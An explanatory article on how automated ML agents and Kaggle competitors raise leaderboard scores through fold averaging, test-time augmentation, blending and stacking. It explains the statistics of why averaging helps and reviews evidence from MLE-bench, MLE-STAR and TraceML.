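# Leaderboard optimisation by automated machine-learning agents: when ensembling, cross-validation and test-time augmentation raise a score without improving the model

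## What do ML agents optimise, and what would count as a better model?

Leaderboard optimisation means repeatedly revising a machine-learning solution to raise its place in a ranking. People have done this for years on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, and ML agents now do it too. An ML agent is a language-model system that writes, runs and revises machine-learning code without step-by-step human direction. Such agents train many models, average the models' predictions and submit the result. On MLE-bench, a benchmark made from 75 past Kaggle competitions, the best agent won a medal in 17% of competitions in late 2024 and in over 60% by early 2026, according to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026). However, the leaderboard has since paused new submissions amid concerns about fairness.

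A higher leaderboard score often reflects better predictions, but it can also result from a lucky choice among many candidates or from using more models for the same task. The score alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

### Data, metrics and competitions

A supervised model learns from labelled examples called training data, such as photographs of skin lesions each labelled "melanoma" or "benign". Because a model can memorise these examples, its score on them is a poor guide to how it will perform on new cases. Practitioners therefore keep some labelled examples back as validation data and use the scores on those to choose between models. These scores become a little less reliable with each choice, and after hundreds of comparisons the winner is partly the model that happened to suit those particular examples. The final score therefore comes from separate test data, which should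 play no part in any choice. The generalisation gap is the difference between a solution's validation score and its test score.

How validation data are held out also matters. Jin and colleagues describe a contest to predict whether a Reddit comment breaks a given rule, in which the test data include rules absent from the 2,029 training rows. A random split would have tested the model only on familiar rules. The agent's solution instead held out one whole rule at a time, so the validation score estimated how well the model handled unfamiliar rules, as the contest required.

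The metric is the formula that turns predictions and true labels into one number. A common one is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a model can have an excellent AUC and still produce probabilities far too high or too low.

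In a Kaggle competition, the organiser publishes labelled training data, unlabelled test inputs and a metric, and teams upload a file of predictions. Kaggle divides the test rows into a public and a private part, usually at random, as Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* describes. A leaderboard shows scores on the public part throughout the contest, but the final ranking depends on the private scores, which appear only at the end. The photo-quality contest that *The Ladder* (2015) reanalysed had 12,000 test rows, 3,600 of them public and 8,400 private, and drew 1,830 submissions. With that many submissions scored on the same 3,600 rows, some will look better than they are by chance. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes the private leaderboard as a safeguard against overfitting to the public one.

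Top finishers receive medals, and the cut-offs depend on how many teams entered. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, apply Kaggle's own rules:

| Size of the contest | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 teams | best 10% | best 20% | best 40% |
| 100 to 249 teams | best 10 teams | best 20% | best 40% |
| 250 to 999 teams | best 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field | best 50 teams | best 100 teams |
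| At least 1,000 teams | best 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field | best 5% | best 10% |

A gold medal meant finishing fifth or better among the 50 teams in a contest on detecting insults, and sixteenth or better among 3,330 teams in one on telling icebergs from ships, according to the counts in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026). Medal rate, the share of an agent's runs that reach a medal threshold, is the usual headline figure. Some work instead reports percentile rank, the share of human entrants that a run outranks. The agent in *AgentGA* (2026) outranked 71% of human entrants on average over 16 competitions, with ranks taken from Kaggle's official leaderboard, not from the agent's own validation score. The benchmark MLE-Dojo uses a similar measure, the average of a submission's relative positions on the public and private leaderboards, as described in *Synthetic Sandbox for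 Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026).

Ranks and medals can exaggerate small differences. In a May 2022 tabular contest with 1,152 teams, a gold medal required an AUC of 0.99823. The code repository of OpenAI's *MLE-bench* lists that leaderboard as crowded, with very little difference between the top and median scores. A tiny gain can move an entry past hundreds of teams.

### How MLE-bench turns contests into tasks

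Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 completed competitions and excluded the less rigorously vetted community contests, which left 586. They screened those by hand and kept 75. They then had to rebuild most of the tests, because Kaggle often keeps the test labels private after a contest ends. They usually took a new test set from the public training data, typically 10% of it. For a 2020 contest on detecting melanoma, whose 33,126 training images came in 16 files, they used two of the files as the new test set and kept the rest as the agent's training data.

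In MLE-bench, the agent receives the contest description, the data, a computer with one graphics processor, and 24 hours to produce a file of predictions. The predictions must come from a model the agent has trained, not from the language model's own knowledge of the answers. A checking tool confirms that the file has the right format but gives no score. On Kaggle, contestants can often make up to five scored submissions a day, but the agent has no public leaderboard to learn from, only the validation scores it computes itself. When the run ends, grading code scores the file locally and compares the result with a stored copy of the human private leaderboard, as though the agent had entered the original contest.

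The comparison with humans is approximate because the human teams were scored on different test rows and most had older tools than the agents have. Chan and colleagues checked that example submissions scored similarly on the old and new test sets, and they expect the scores to be comparable "especially on average". That is reasonable for an average over 75 contests but less so for any single medal. A full pass through the benchmark takes 1,800 hours of processor time, so many experiments use only the 22 low-complexity competitions, a subset called MLE-bench Lite.

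### One run of an agent

AIDE, the strongest of the three agent programs that Chan and colleagues tried, illustrates the basic loop well. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) describes AIDE as a search through a tree of Python scripts.

The agent begins by writing several drafts, each with a plan of three to five sentences and a script that trains a model, evaluates it and writes a submission file. It runs the script and gets back either an error or a validation score, normally the average over five rounds of training and testing on different parts of the data. After an error, the agent sends the error message to the language model and asks for a repaired script. After a successful run, it makes one measurable change to the script with the best validation score so far, such as adding an input feature or using a different network. The next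 prompt includes a running summary of earlier designs and their scores. The agent keeps old scripts in a tree, so one script can have many descendants, and the search moves to another branch whenever a script there has the best score. The agent stops when time runs out or it reaches a cap on the number of scripts, then uses the best-scoring script for the submission.

Other agents change the search rule. Toledo and colleagues also tested Monte Carlo tree search, which sometimes explores less promising branches, and an evolutionary search with a crossover step that merges two scripts into one.

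All these variants optimise the validation score. *MARS* (2026) formalises this. Let *f*(*s*, *D*, *M*) be the score of solution *s* on data *D* under metric *M*. The goal is a high *f*(*s*, *D*_test, *M*), but the agent cannot observe the test score, so it searches within its time budget for the solution with the best *f*(*s*, *D*_val, *M*).

*AIRA_2* (2026) traces the resulting generalisation gap to two sources. First, the agent reports its own metric, so if a bug in a script inflates the score, the search favours that script. Second, the same validation data both steer the search and pick the final submission, so the agent fits them more closely the longer it runs. The loop also rewards any change that raises the score, so training five copies of a model and averaging them counts as much as a better idea about the data if it raises the score equally.

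### Folds, augmented copies and blends

K-fold cross-validation splits the labelled data into *k* parts and trains *k* models, each on all parts but one. Each model then predicts the part left out of its training, which gives one out-of-fold prediction per labelled row. Fold averaging means submitting the mean of the *k* models' test predictions.

Test-time augmentation runs a trained model on several altered copies of an input, such as flipped or rotated versions of a photograph, and averages the predictions without changing the model.

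Blending combines the predictions of several models using chosen weights. Stacking trains another model on their out-of-fold predictions to learn how much weight to give each model.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 labelled photographs. It splits them into five parts of 200 and trains a small network five times, each time on 800 photographs, which yields an out-of-fold prediction for all 1,000. It does the same with a large network. For each test photograph, each of the ten networks predicts once on the original and once on its mirror image, giving twenty predictions. The agent averages the ten from the small networks and the ten from the large ones separately, then blends the two averages with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, because those weights scored best on the out-of-fold predictions. It submits only the blended prediction for each test photograph.

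Real pipelines look much like this. The one in *Segmentation of Skin Lesions and their Attributes Using Multi-Scale Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) runs all five fold models on every test image, averages over several augmentations and merges the outputs of different models. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* describes a first-place entry from March 2026. Language-model agents ran 850 experiments for it, saving out-of-fold and test predictions as they went, and the final entry was a four-level stack of 150 models. A human competitor guided those agents, so they don't meet the strict definition of an ML agent, but an unsupervised agent could also write such a pipeline.

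### Three ways to gain without a better model

A better model here means a single trained model that makes smaller errors on the cases it will meet. A score can rise without a better model if the gain disappears on fresh data, comes only from averaging more predictions, or holds on similar data but fails on the data met in use. Later sections examine the evidence for each possibility. The 2020 melanoma contest, now part of MLE-bench, is a useful first example of all three because its human winners published unusually full results. Their entry, described in *Identifying Melanoma Images using EfficientNet Ensemble* (Ha, Liu and Liu, 2020), combined 18 models, each trained on five folds, and beat more than 3,300 teams. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) counts 90 sets of weights in the ensemble.

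A gain that disappears on new data usually comes from selection bias or leakage. Selection bias is the amount by which the best observed score among many candidates overstates that candidate's true performance. Leakage is information that reaches a model or its evaluation but would not be available for new cases. The melanoma contest was prone to selection bias because its public test set was only a tenth the size of the training set. If melanomas were as rare there as in the training images, it held about sixty of them. Ha and colleagues found essentially no correlation between their single models' public scores and their main cross-validation score, and they ignored the public leaderboard while developing models. This was wise, since the model with the second-best public score of the 18 had the worst private score.

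The winning ensemble scored 0.9600 in cross-validation on that year's images and 0.9490 on the private leaderboard. In the published table, the 18 single models fell by almost the same amount, from an average of about 0.9395 to 0.9289, which suggests that combining them did not cause the drop. The private images may simply have been harder.

In the same figures, the ensemble beat its average member by about 0.020, both in cross-validation and on the private leaderboard. On the private leaderboard it also beat the best single model, which scored 0.9408, by 0.008. The ensemble's predictions really were better than any single member's, because errors that differ between models partly cancel when averaged. But none of the 18 models had improved, so the gain is not evidence that a particular network or training method is better. Comparing one agent's ensemble with another agent's single model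 would likewise be weak evidence of which agent had understood the data.

It is harder to establish whether a gain persists in use. Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence*, ran the winning ensemble on 603 lesions that dermatologists had already chosen for biopsy, and measured an AUC of 0.857. That is far below the ensemble's headline contest score of 0.949, but close to the 0.854 it had scored on the biopsy-confirmed part of the contest's test set. The ensemble seems to have worked about as well as before, on a harder mix of cases than the headline score covered. Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, tested the ensemble in German university hospitals, averaging its predictions over six real photographs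 of each lesion. They measured an AUC of 0.916 overall and between 0.775 and 0.937 in individual hospitals, though the lowest figure is based on only 66 lesions.

These figures measure overall performance, so they don't show how much averaging improved it. To learn whether the advantage from averaging carried over to the clinic, we would need to compare the ensemble with its single members on the same patients. A medal on MLE-bench cannot show whether an advantage carries over in this way, because Chan and colleagues kept only competitions whose training and test data come from the same distribution.

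## How does averaging predictions raise a score?

Averaging helped the winning melanoma entry because its models' mistakes partly cancelled. Mistakes that all the models in an ensemble share remain in the average, so the benefit depends heavily on how different the models are and, beyond the first few, much less on how many there are.

### The variance of an average

A network's prediction for one patient changes from run to run when each training run uses new random starting weights and a new sample of training data. The expected squared error of that prediction has three parts: noise in the label, squared bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the truth and the mean prediction over all possible runs, and variance is the spread of single runs around that mean. Averaging the predictions from several runs reduces only the variance.

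Suppose there are *M* predictions, each with variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ, so that their covariance is ρσ². The variance of their sum contains *M* variances and *M*(*M* − 1) covariances, because each pair counts twice. Dividing the sum by *M* divides its variance by *M*²:

Var(mean) = [*M*σ² + *M*(*M* − 1)ρσ²] / *M*² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / *M*

The formula applies to any equally correlated measurements. *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) proves it for website experiments in which one user contributes several data points.

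With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.8, a single model has a variance of 1, the average of five has 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84, and the average of fifty has 0.804. Adding more models can't bring the variance below 0.8. The first five achieve 0.16 of the possible reduction of 0.20, and the next forty-five add only 0.036. If the correlation were 0.5, five models would bring the variance down to 0.6. An agent with a few hours left will usually gain more from adding one good model of a different kind than from adding dozens of near copies.

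### Disagreement and the shape of the metric

The variance formula describes an average over hypothetical training runs. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact identity for whatever models one actually has. Let *f*ᵢ be the prediction of model *i*, *w*ᵢ its weight, *f̄* the weighted mean and *y* the truth, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. Write each error *f*ᵢ − *y* as (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*) + (*f̄* − *y*), square it and take the weighted average. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero, which leaves:

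(*f̄* − *y*)² = Σ *w*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *y*)² − Σ *w*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)²

The squared error of the averaged prediction equals the average squared error of the individual models minus their disagreement, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. If the truth is 10 and two models predict 8 and 11, their squared errors are 4 and 1, which average 2.5. Their mean prediction, 9.5, has a squared error of only 0.25. The difference, 2.25, is the ambiguity.

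The ambiguity cannot be negative, so the average never does worse than its typical member, though it can easily do worse than its best one. If the true value is 10 and the two models predict 10 and 14, the first is exactly right and the average is off by 2. The melanoma ensemble also beat its best member by much less than it beat its average member, although the identity does not hold for AUC.

Log loss, a common metric for probabilities, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the correct answer. This curve is convex (it bends upwards), so the average of two different probabilities has a lower loss than the average of their losses. Suppose two models assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct class. Their losses are 0.105 and 0.693, with an average of 0.399. The averaged probability, 0.7, has a loss of 0.357. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*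 (2023) extends the ambiguity decomposition to a range of such losses, each with its own measure of disagreement.

Mattei and Garreau (2023) show in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* that adding a member to an ensemble never raises the loss on average, provided the loss is convex and the members are exchangeable. Exchangeable roughly means that we have no reason to expect one member to be better than another or to treat any pair differently. The proof uses the fact that the mean of *K* predictions is also the mean of the *K* smaller averages that each leave out one prediction. By convexity, the loss of the full average is no higher than the mean loss of those smaller averages.

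Adding a model to an equally weighted average can raise the variance if the models are not exchangeable. For example, the mean of two independent models, each with a variance of 1, has a variance of 0.5. Adding an exact copy of the first model gives that model two-thirds of the weight and raises the variance to 0.56. An agent that fills its ensemble with small variations on one script can raise the variance in the same way.

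Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is not convex, so combining models can lower it. Suppose three independent models vote on a yes-or-no question. The majority is right 65% of the time if each model has a 60% chance of being right, but only 35% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Mattei and Garreau prove more generally that adding members to a large ensemble makes its answer more reliable on cases where it tends towards the right answer and less reliable where it tends towards the wrong one. In their example of a network that distinguished melanomas from harmless keratoses, log loss fell steadily as the ensemble grew, but overall accuracy followed no clear pattern.

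The effect of disagreement on accuracy also depends on the error rate. *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) divides the rate at which members disagree by their average error rate. When this ratio is small, voting cannot improve accuracy much. In a two-class task, a ratio above one guarantees an improvement, under a condition that excludes ensembles whose majority is wrong too often.

### What differs between the members

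**Seed averaging** trains one model design several times on the same data, each time with a different random seed, and averages the predictions. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Because all the members learn from the same rows, any peculiarity of those rows shifts their predictions in the same direction. In the variance formula, ρσ² is the variance from the training sample and (1 − ρ)σ² is the variance from the seed. Seed averaging can remove only the second part. It may help a lot when a network's results vary widely between seeds, but it doesn't help ordinary linear regression, which gives the same answer every time.

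**Fold averaging** also changes the training rows. With five folds, each model trains on 80% of the data, and any two models share three-quarters of their training rows. The models should differ somewhat more than seed copies do, but each learns from less data. Krogh and Vedelsby tested this trade-off by training five small networks on 200 points from a square wave, holding out a different 40 points from each. The ensemble did about as well as one whose members all used the full 200, so the extra disagreement roughly made up for the lost data. In other set-ups, the ensemble with held-out data sometimes did better and sometimes did worse.

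The main alternative to averaging fold models is refitting, which uses cross-validation to choose the settings and then trains on all the rows. *Better by Default* (2024) compared the two approaches for a neural network and for boosted decision trees. Five models clearly beat one under either approach, according to the summary in *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of models for tabular data. Five fold models beat a single refitted model for the neural network, but not consistently for the trees. Five refitted models, which amount to seed averaging on the full data, mostly beat five fold models. However, refitting leaves no held-out rows for scoring the final models. Fold averaging also takes an agent almost no extra computation, because it has already trained the fold models to obtain a validation score.

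*Neural Field Ensembles for Aerodynamic Surface Prediction* (Salesses, Sainvitu and Benamara, 2026) describes the winning entry in a challenge to predict pressure and friction on an aircraft's surface. The entry combined an ensemble of neural networks with k-fold cross-validation, trained on only 312 simulated flights. It scored 8.81 out of 10 on the hidden test set, against 8.64 for the organisers' strongest baseline. Half the score measured overall fit, and the other half depended on the single worst simulation for each predicted quantity. Fold averaging could suit even this unusual metric because both the squared errors and the worst-case errors are convex, so an averaged entry could not score below the average of its members' scores.

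**Test-time augmentation** averages one trained model's predictions over altered copies of the same input. The predictions all come from the same weights, so they share the same gaps in what the model learned. Averaging can reduce only the model's sensitivity to details that should not matter, such as a lesion's orientation in a photograph. A model that already gives the same answer for every flipped copy gains nothing. Some predictions may also be worse than others, because the model may handle an altered image less well than the original.

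**Weighted blends** usually combine different kinds of model, such as a neural network and boosted trees. Their errors tend to be less correlated, so averaging reduces the error more, but one model may be much better than the other. Suppose the stronger model has an error variance of 1, the weaker has 1.5, and neither is biased. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, equal weights give a variance of 0.93 and the best weights, about 0.70 and 0.30, give 0.88. With a correlation of 0.9, equal weights give 1.18, which is worse than using the stronger model alone, and the best choice is to leave the weaker model out. Krogh and Vedelsby also note that a member can be so poor, or so similar to the rest, that its optimal weight is zero.

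**Greedy ensemble selection** automates the choice of members and weights. Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues introduced it in *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models* for libraries of thousands of trained models. The procedure starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the model that most improves the averaged prediction on held-out data. In the usual version, a model can be added more than once, and the number of times it is added becomes its weight. *HAPEns* (2026) defines ensemble selection in general as any method that produces such a list of weights from a pool of trained models.

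The procedure needs only a score, so it can directly optimise accuracy, AUC or whatever other metric the contest uses. It may skip the second-best model in the library because that model makes the same errors as the best one, and add a weaker model that makes different errors. With thousands of candidate models, it can also fit the weights to chance patterns in the held-out rows.

**Stacking** trains a further model to combine the base models' predictions. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) describes a standard method, which fits the combining weights to the base models' out-of-fold predictions and then retrains the base models on all the data for use on new cases. The predictions must be out-of-fold because a base model that has memorised its training rows would look far too reliable on them.

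A flexible stacker can also correct errors that the base models share. If every model predicts house prices 5% too low, any weighted average of them is also 5% too low, but a second-level model can learn to raise the result. It can also rely on one model for cheap houses and another for expensive ones. Stacking can therefore help more than simple averaging, but it can also overfit more. *PSEO* (2025) tuned the design of the stack and obtained the best average test rank, 2.96, among 16 methods on 80 datasets. The methods it was compared with included other ensembles, so this result is mainly evidence about how to combine models.

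### The out-of-fold score describes a different predictor

An agent that uses fold averaging often treats its out-of-fold score as a forecast of the test score. However, each out-of-fold prediction comes from one fold model, while each test prediction is the mean of *k* fold models. In the example of the 1,000 photographs, the blended out-of-fold prediction for a photograph uses two networks, one small and one large, while the submitted prediction for a test photograph uses ten.

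Cross-validation scores are easy to misread even without fold averaging. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) points out that cross-validation estimates the average performance of several fitted models, and so evaluates a modelling strategy rather than any one model. With fold averaging, the submission is the average of those models' predictions, which cross-validation has not scored.

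The difference can be large. If σ² is still 1 and ρ is still 0.8, and bias and label noise add 0.5 to the squared error, each fold model has an expected squared error of 1.50, which is what the out-of-fold score estimates. Averaging the predictions of five fold models lowers the expected error to 1.34. The submission will therefore tend to do better than its out-of-fold score, even without luck or leakage.

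For squared error, Krogh and Vedelsby correct the average out-of-fold error by subtracting the ambiguity, which is how much the fold models disagree. Calculating the ambiguity requires no labels, so one can measure it on unlabelled inputs, including the test inputs. In the example, the expected ambiguity is 0.16, and subtracting it gives the correct error of 1.34. In Krogh and Vedelsby's square-wave experiment, this estimate agreed well with the ensemble's true error.

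An agent that ignores the mismatch can submit the wrong solution. Suppose candidate A has an out-of-fold error of 1.50 and its fold models barely disagree, with an ambiguity of 0.02. Candidate B has an out-of-fold error of 1.55 and an ambiguity of 0.16. The agent would choose A based on out-of-fold error, but B's fold average should have an error of 1.39, compared with 1.48 for A's.

The mismatch can also hide an inflated validation score. Suppose a long search has made the out-of-fold error look 0.10 too low, so the agent reports 1.40 when the true error of its fold models is 1.50. The averaged submission still has a test error of 1.34, so the test result looks better than the validation result. A generalisation gap close to zero is therefore weak evidence that the validation score was accurate, unless both scores describe the same predictor.

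*SpiderNets* (2025), a study of models that predict how much fear an image causes, reports the error of single models as its main result and the error of a ten-model average as a secondary one. It repeated cross-validation ten times, so each image had ten out-of-fold predictions to average. The study also warns that the ten models had jointly trained on more images than any one of them, which could make the averaged result look better than averaging alone would.

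### When test-time augmentation corrects and when it corrupts

Test-time augmentation can change a wrong prediction into a right one, but it can also do the reverse. Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which a model makes a yes-or-no prediction on an original image and on one altered copy. Code the labels and predictions as +1 and −1, and average the two predictions. Let *e* be the error rate on originals, *e*ₐ the error rate on altered copies and *d* the rate at which the two predictions disagree. Their result then simplifies to:

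change in error = (*e*ₐ − *e*)/2 − *d*/4

Here the penalty for a tie is a quarter of that for a wrong answer. Averaging the predictions on an original image and an altered copy helps only if they disagree at more than twice the extra error rate on copies. If the model errs on 10% of originals and 12% of copies, the two predictions must disagree on more than 4% of images. *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation* (2024) applies the ambiguity decomposition to altered copies and similarly concludes that the predictions on them need to be both accurate and diverse.

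Two experiments on test-time augmentation (TTA) found very different effects. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020) studied networks trained on large photo collections such as ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (Medeiros, 2026) used small medical images. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are widely used image networks with 18 and 50 layers.

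| Experiment | Images and model | Altered copies | Accuracy without averaging | Accuracy with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanmugam and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 30 | 69.4% | 71.0% |
| Shanmugam and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 30 | 75.8% | 76.9% |
| Shanmugam and colleagues | CIFAR-100 (small photos), 7-layer network | 30 | 74.2% | 75.5% |
| Shanmugam and colleagues | CIFAR-100 (small photos), 7-layer network | 128 | 74.4% | 73.4% |
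| Medeiros | Skin lesions, ResNet-18 | 50 | 74.2% | 75.8% |
| Medeiros | Blood cells, ResNet-18 | 50 | 95.7% | 85.7% |
| Medeiros | Bowel tissue, ResNet-18 | 50 | 87.0% | 55.4% |

Shanmugam and colleagues nearly always found a net gain from test-time augmentation, but it also introduced many errors. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a little over a third of the labels that changed were wrong after the change. Many of these errors came from crops and zooms, which favour small or off-centre objects. For one image labelled "palace", augmentation changed the prediction to "dome". Among flower photographs, crops helped with roses, whose petals have a distinctive texture, but hurt with bougainvilleas, because a crop can cut off the white stamen that identifies them.

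Some altered copies of an image should count less than others in the average. Shanmugam and colleagues learned a weight for each alteration from labelled images, and on ImageNet the learned weights excluded the copies with a 10% zoom. For one small network on the flower images, plain averaging raised accuracy from 90.3% to 90.5%, while learned weights raised it to 92.6%.

Medeiros found that augmentation lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, though by less than one percentage point in three of them. The loss looks like bias rather than random error, because replacing the original with a single altered copy lowered accuracy by up to 43 points, and adding more copies recovered only part of that. Medeiros writes in the abstract that the loss grows with more copies, but the paper's curves do not support this.

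Medeiros mainly blames batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales its inputs using averages recorded during training, which the altered images no longer matched. Batch normalisation cannot be the whole cause, because two simpler models without such layers also lost about eight and nine points on the blood cells. Leaving the original image out of the average increased the losses. With one altered copy, adding the original reduced a small network's loss on bowel tissue from 37.0 points to 8.6, but the benefit faded once there were ten or more copies.

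The test was also unusually hard. The images measured only 28 by 28 pixels, so even a slight rotation changed many of them, and the models had trained only on unaltered images. The ImageNet models in the earlier experiment had trained with flips and crops, and their averages included the unaltered view. Medeiros's results are therefore a good reason to check augmentation on validation data each time, but they are a poor estimate of its effect in a typical competition entry.

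Bai and colleagues report a better result using copies made by an image generator. They averaged the network's internal features across each picture and its generated copies, giving the original half the weight. On a task with five classes and one labelled example of each, a standard model's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 62.9% with one generated copy, 64.6% with two and 64.9% with three. Some of that gain may come from what the generator had learned from its own training images rather than from averaging.

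Averaging predictions over altered copies of an input doesn't help if an alteration changes the correct label. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9, and mirroring an X-ray swaps left and right. If the label depends on orientation in this way, the average includes predictions that are wrong for the original image.

### Thresholds and calibration

Probabilities are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Averaging can spoil calibration. Suppose one model gives a lesion a 90% chance of being melanoma because of its colour, and another gives it 90% because of its shape. If melanoma is rare and the two clues are largely independent, the true chance given both is higher than 90%, but the average stays at 90%. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) found, in theory and in experiments, that averaging the predictions of calibrated models makes the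 result underconfident. If the models are overconfident, as neural networks often are, averaging can improve calibration by lowering their confidence.

One remedy is temperature scaling, which uses a single number, fitted to held-out data, to make all the probabilities more or less extreme. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) describes averaging first and calibrating afterwards. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) explains that this order keeps the ensemble's predicted class, whereas scaling the members before averaging can change it. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), an ensemble that forecast El Niño was underconfident, mostly at short range, and scaling after averaging largely corrected this. In *Beyond IID*, recalibrating the finished ensembles improved log loss for most methods. An underconfident average still has a log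 loss no worse than that of its typical member, but calibration could lower it further.

Averaging is less reliable for metrics that depend on a threshold. Suppose an agent finds that 0.5 is the best threshold for its out-of-fold predictions and applies it to the fold average. Five fold models might give a case probabilities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. Two of the models would flag the case, but the mean of all five is 0.48, so the average would not. Averages are less spread out than single predictions, so when positive cases are rare, fewer of those cases may cross the old threshold.

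*Adam-Smith at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (2023), a contest entry that identified human values in written arguments, avoided this problem by holding out 300 examples from every model. It averaged all the models' predictions on those examples and used the averages to choose the threshold. This left 300 fewer examples for training.

### Better predictions from the same models

With suitable members and a suitable metric, the gain from averaging does not depend on having chosen a lucky candidate, so it should appear again on new data similar to the test set. *Beyond IID* compared eight conventional algorithms on 142 datasets, first with tuned settings and then with several tuned versions combined. Combining them lowered the average test error of all eight. On a scale where 0 is the best of 27 methods and 1 the worst, the error of RealMLP, a neural network, fell from 0.166 to 0.121, and that of CatBoost,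 a boosted-tree method, fell from 0.174 to 0.167. The tuned versions already used fold averaging, so these figures measure only the additional gain from combining different settings.

Someone who can run the whole RealMLP ensemble on every new case will get better predictions, as long as those cases resemble the test data, even though no single version of the model became more accurate.

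## How do ML agents use ensembles, and what do they gain and pay?

An ML agent can combine models by a fixed recipe, such as averaging the predictions of models trained on five folds, or it can work out a new combination for each contest, usually by trying several and comparing their validation scores. Whoever uses the result has to run every model for every prediction, and leaderboard scores don't reflect this extra computation.

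### How MLE-STAR merges its solutions

*MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with a separate ensembling stage. Before that stage, the agent searches the web for four suitable models, writes a simple script for each and ranks the scripts by validation score. It adds the other models to the best script one at a time, averaging their predictions, and stops when an addition lowers the score. It then switches off parts of the script to find which matters most, and tries several rewrites of that part.

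In the experiments, the agent ran this whole process twice in parallel, which gave it two finished solutions to merge. The ensemble stage then works as follows:

1. The language model reads both scripts and proposes a plan for merging them, typically a plain average at first.
2. A second prompt turns the plan into a single script, which trains both solutions, combines their predictions and prints a validation score.
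3. The language model sees every earlier plan with its score and proposes a different one.
4. After five rounds, the agent keeps the merged script with the best validation score.

The example plans come from a practice contest about passengers on a fictional spaceship. The first plan averaged the probabilities from AutoGluon, an automated machine-learning library, and LightGBM, a boosted-tree method. The second trained a logistic regression on the two models' predictions. This was unsound as written because the predictions were not out-of-fold, although MLE-STAR passes its scripts through a leakage checker. The third plan tried weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the pair that scored best on a fifth of the training data.

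The agent picks its final answer only from the merged scripts, so it submits a merger even if one of the two solutions scored better alone, unless a plan happens to give the other zero weight. Keeping the best of five plans also slightly inflates the winning validation score.

### What the merging stage added

Nam and colleagues tested the stage on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, with three runs per competition and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the language model. The margins below are one standard error, and the last column shows medal counts calculated from the medal rates.

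| Final stage | Above median | Gold | Any medal | Medals in 66 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% ± 6.1 | 25.8% ± 5.4 | 37.9% ± 6.0 | 25 |
| Pick the solution with the best validation score | 62.1% ± 6.0 | 28.8% ± 5.6 | 42.4% ± 6.1 | 28 |
| Average the solutions | 60.6% ± 6.1 | 25.8% ± 9.4 | 43.9% ± 6.2 | 29 |
| Follow the agent's own best plan | 63.6% ± 6.0 | 30.3% ± 5.7 | 43.9% ± 6.2 | 29 |

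The margin of 9.4 is probably a misprint for 5.4, since the same gold rate has a margin of 5.4 in the first row.

Compared with having no final stage, the agent won four more medals with the full ensemble stage and three more by picking the better solution without combining any. Most of the benefit may therefore come from having a second solution to choose from. With its own ensemble plans, the agent won as many medals as with a plain average, but three more of them were gold.

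All these differences are small compared with the noise. If the rows were independent, the standard error of the six-point difference between the first and last rows would be almost nine points. A paired comparison on the same competitions might be more precise, but Nam and colleagues don't report one. AIDE won 17 medals with the same language model, so MLE-STAR's other parts seem to have contributed more than its ensemble stage.

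The first row also includes some ensembling, because the agent has by then averaged the models it found on the web. The experiment therefore measures what a second layer of ensembling adds, and is little evidence of the value of ensembling as a whole.

### New members and new weights

In *TraceML*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared how agents and people develop their competition entries. They reconstructed 4,465 human trajectories, each the sequence of versions that one person saved, from public Kaggle notebooks in 134 competitions. They also ran two agents on seven of those competitions, which account for 430 of the human trajectories. Codex, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, edits a single working directory, while MLEvolve grows a tree of solutions. Both used the language model gpt-5.4-mini, and the main comparison covers 12-hour runs. The researchers then used a small language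 model to label what each edit changed.

Codex devoted 19.7% of its labelled actions to ensembling, compared with 6.3% for people and 6.0% for MLEvolve. It also started early, with ensembling making up 22.6% of its actions in the first fifth of a run. Among stronger human competitors, the share rose from 7.3% in the first fifth to 11.3% in the last.

In 78% of its ensemble edits, Codex only reweighted models it already had. MLEvolve mostly averaged copies of a model trained with different seeds. The top human competitors most often added a new model.

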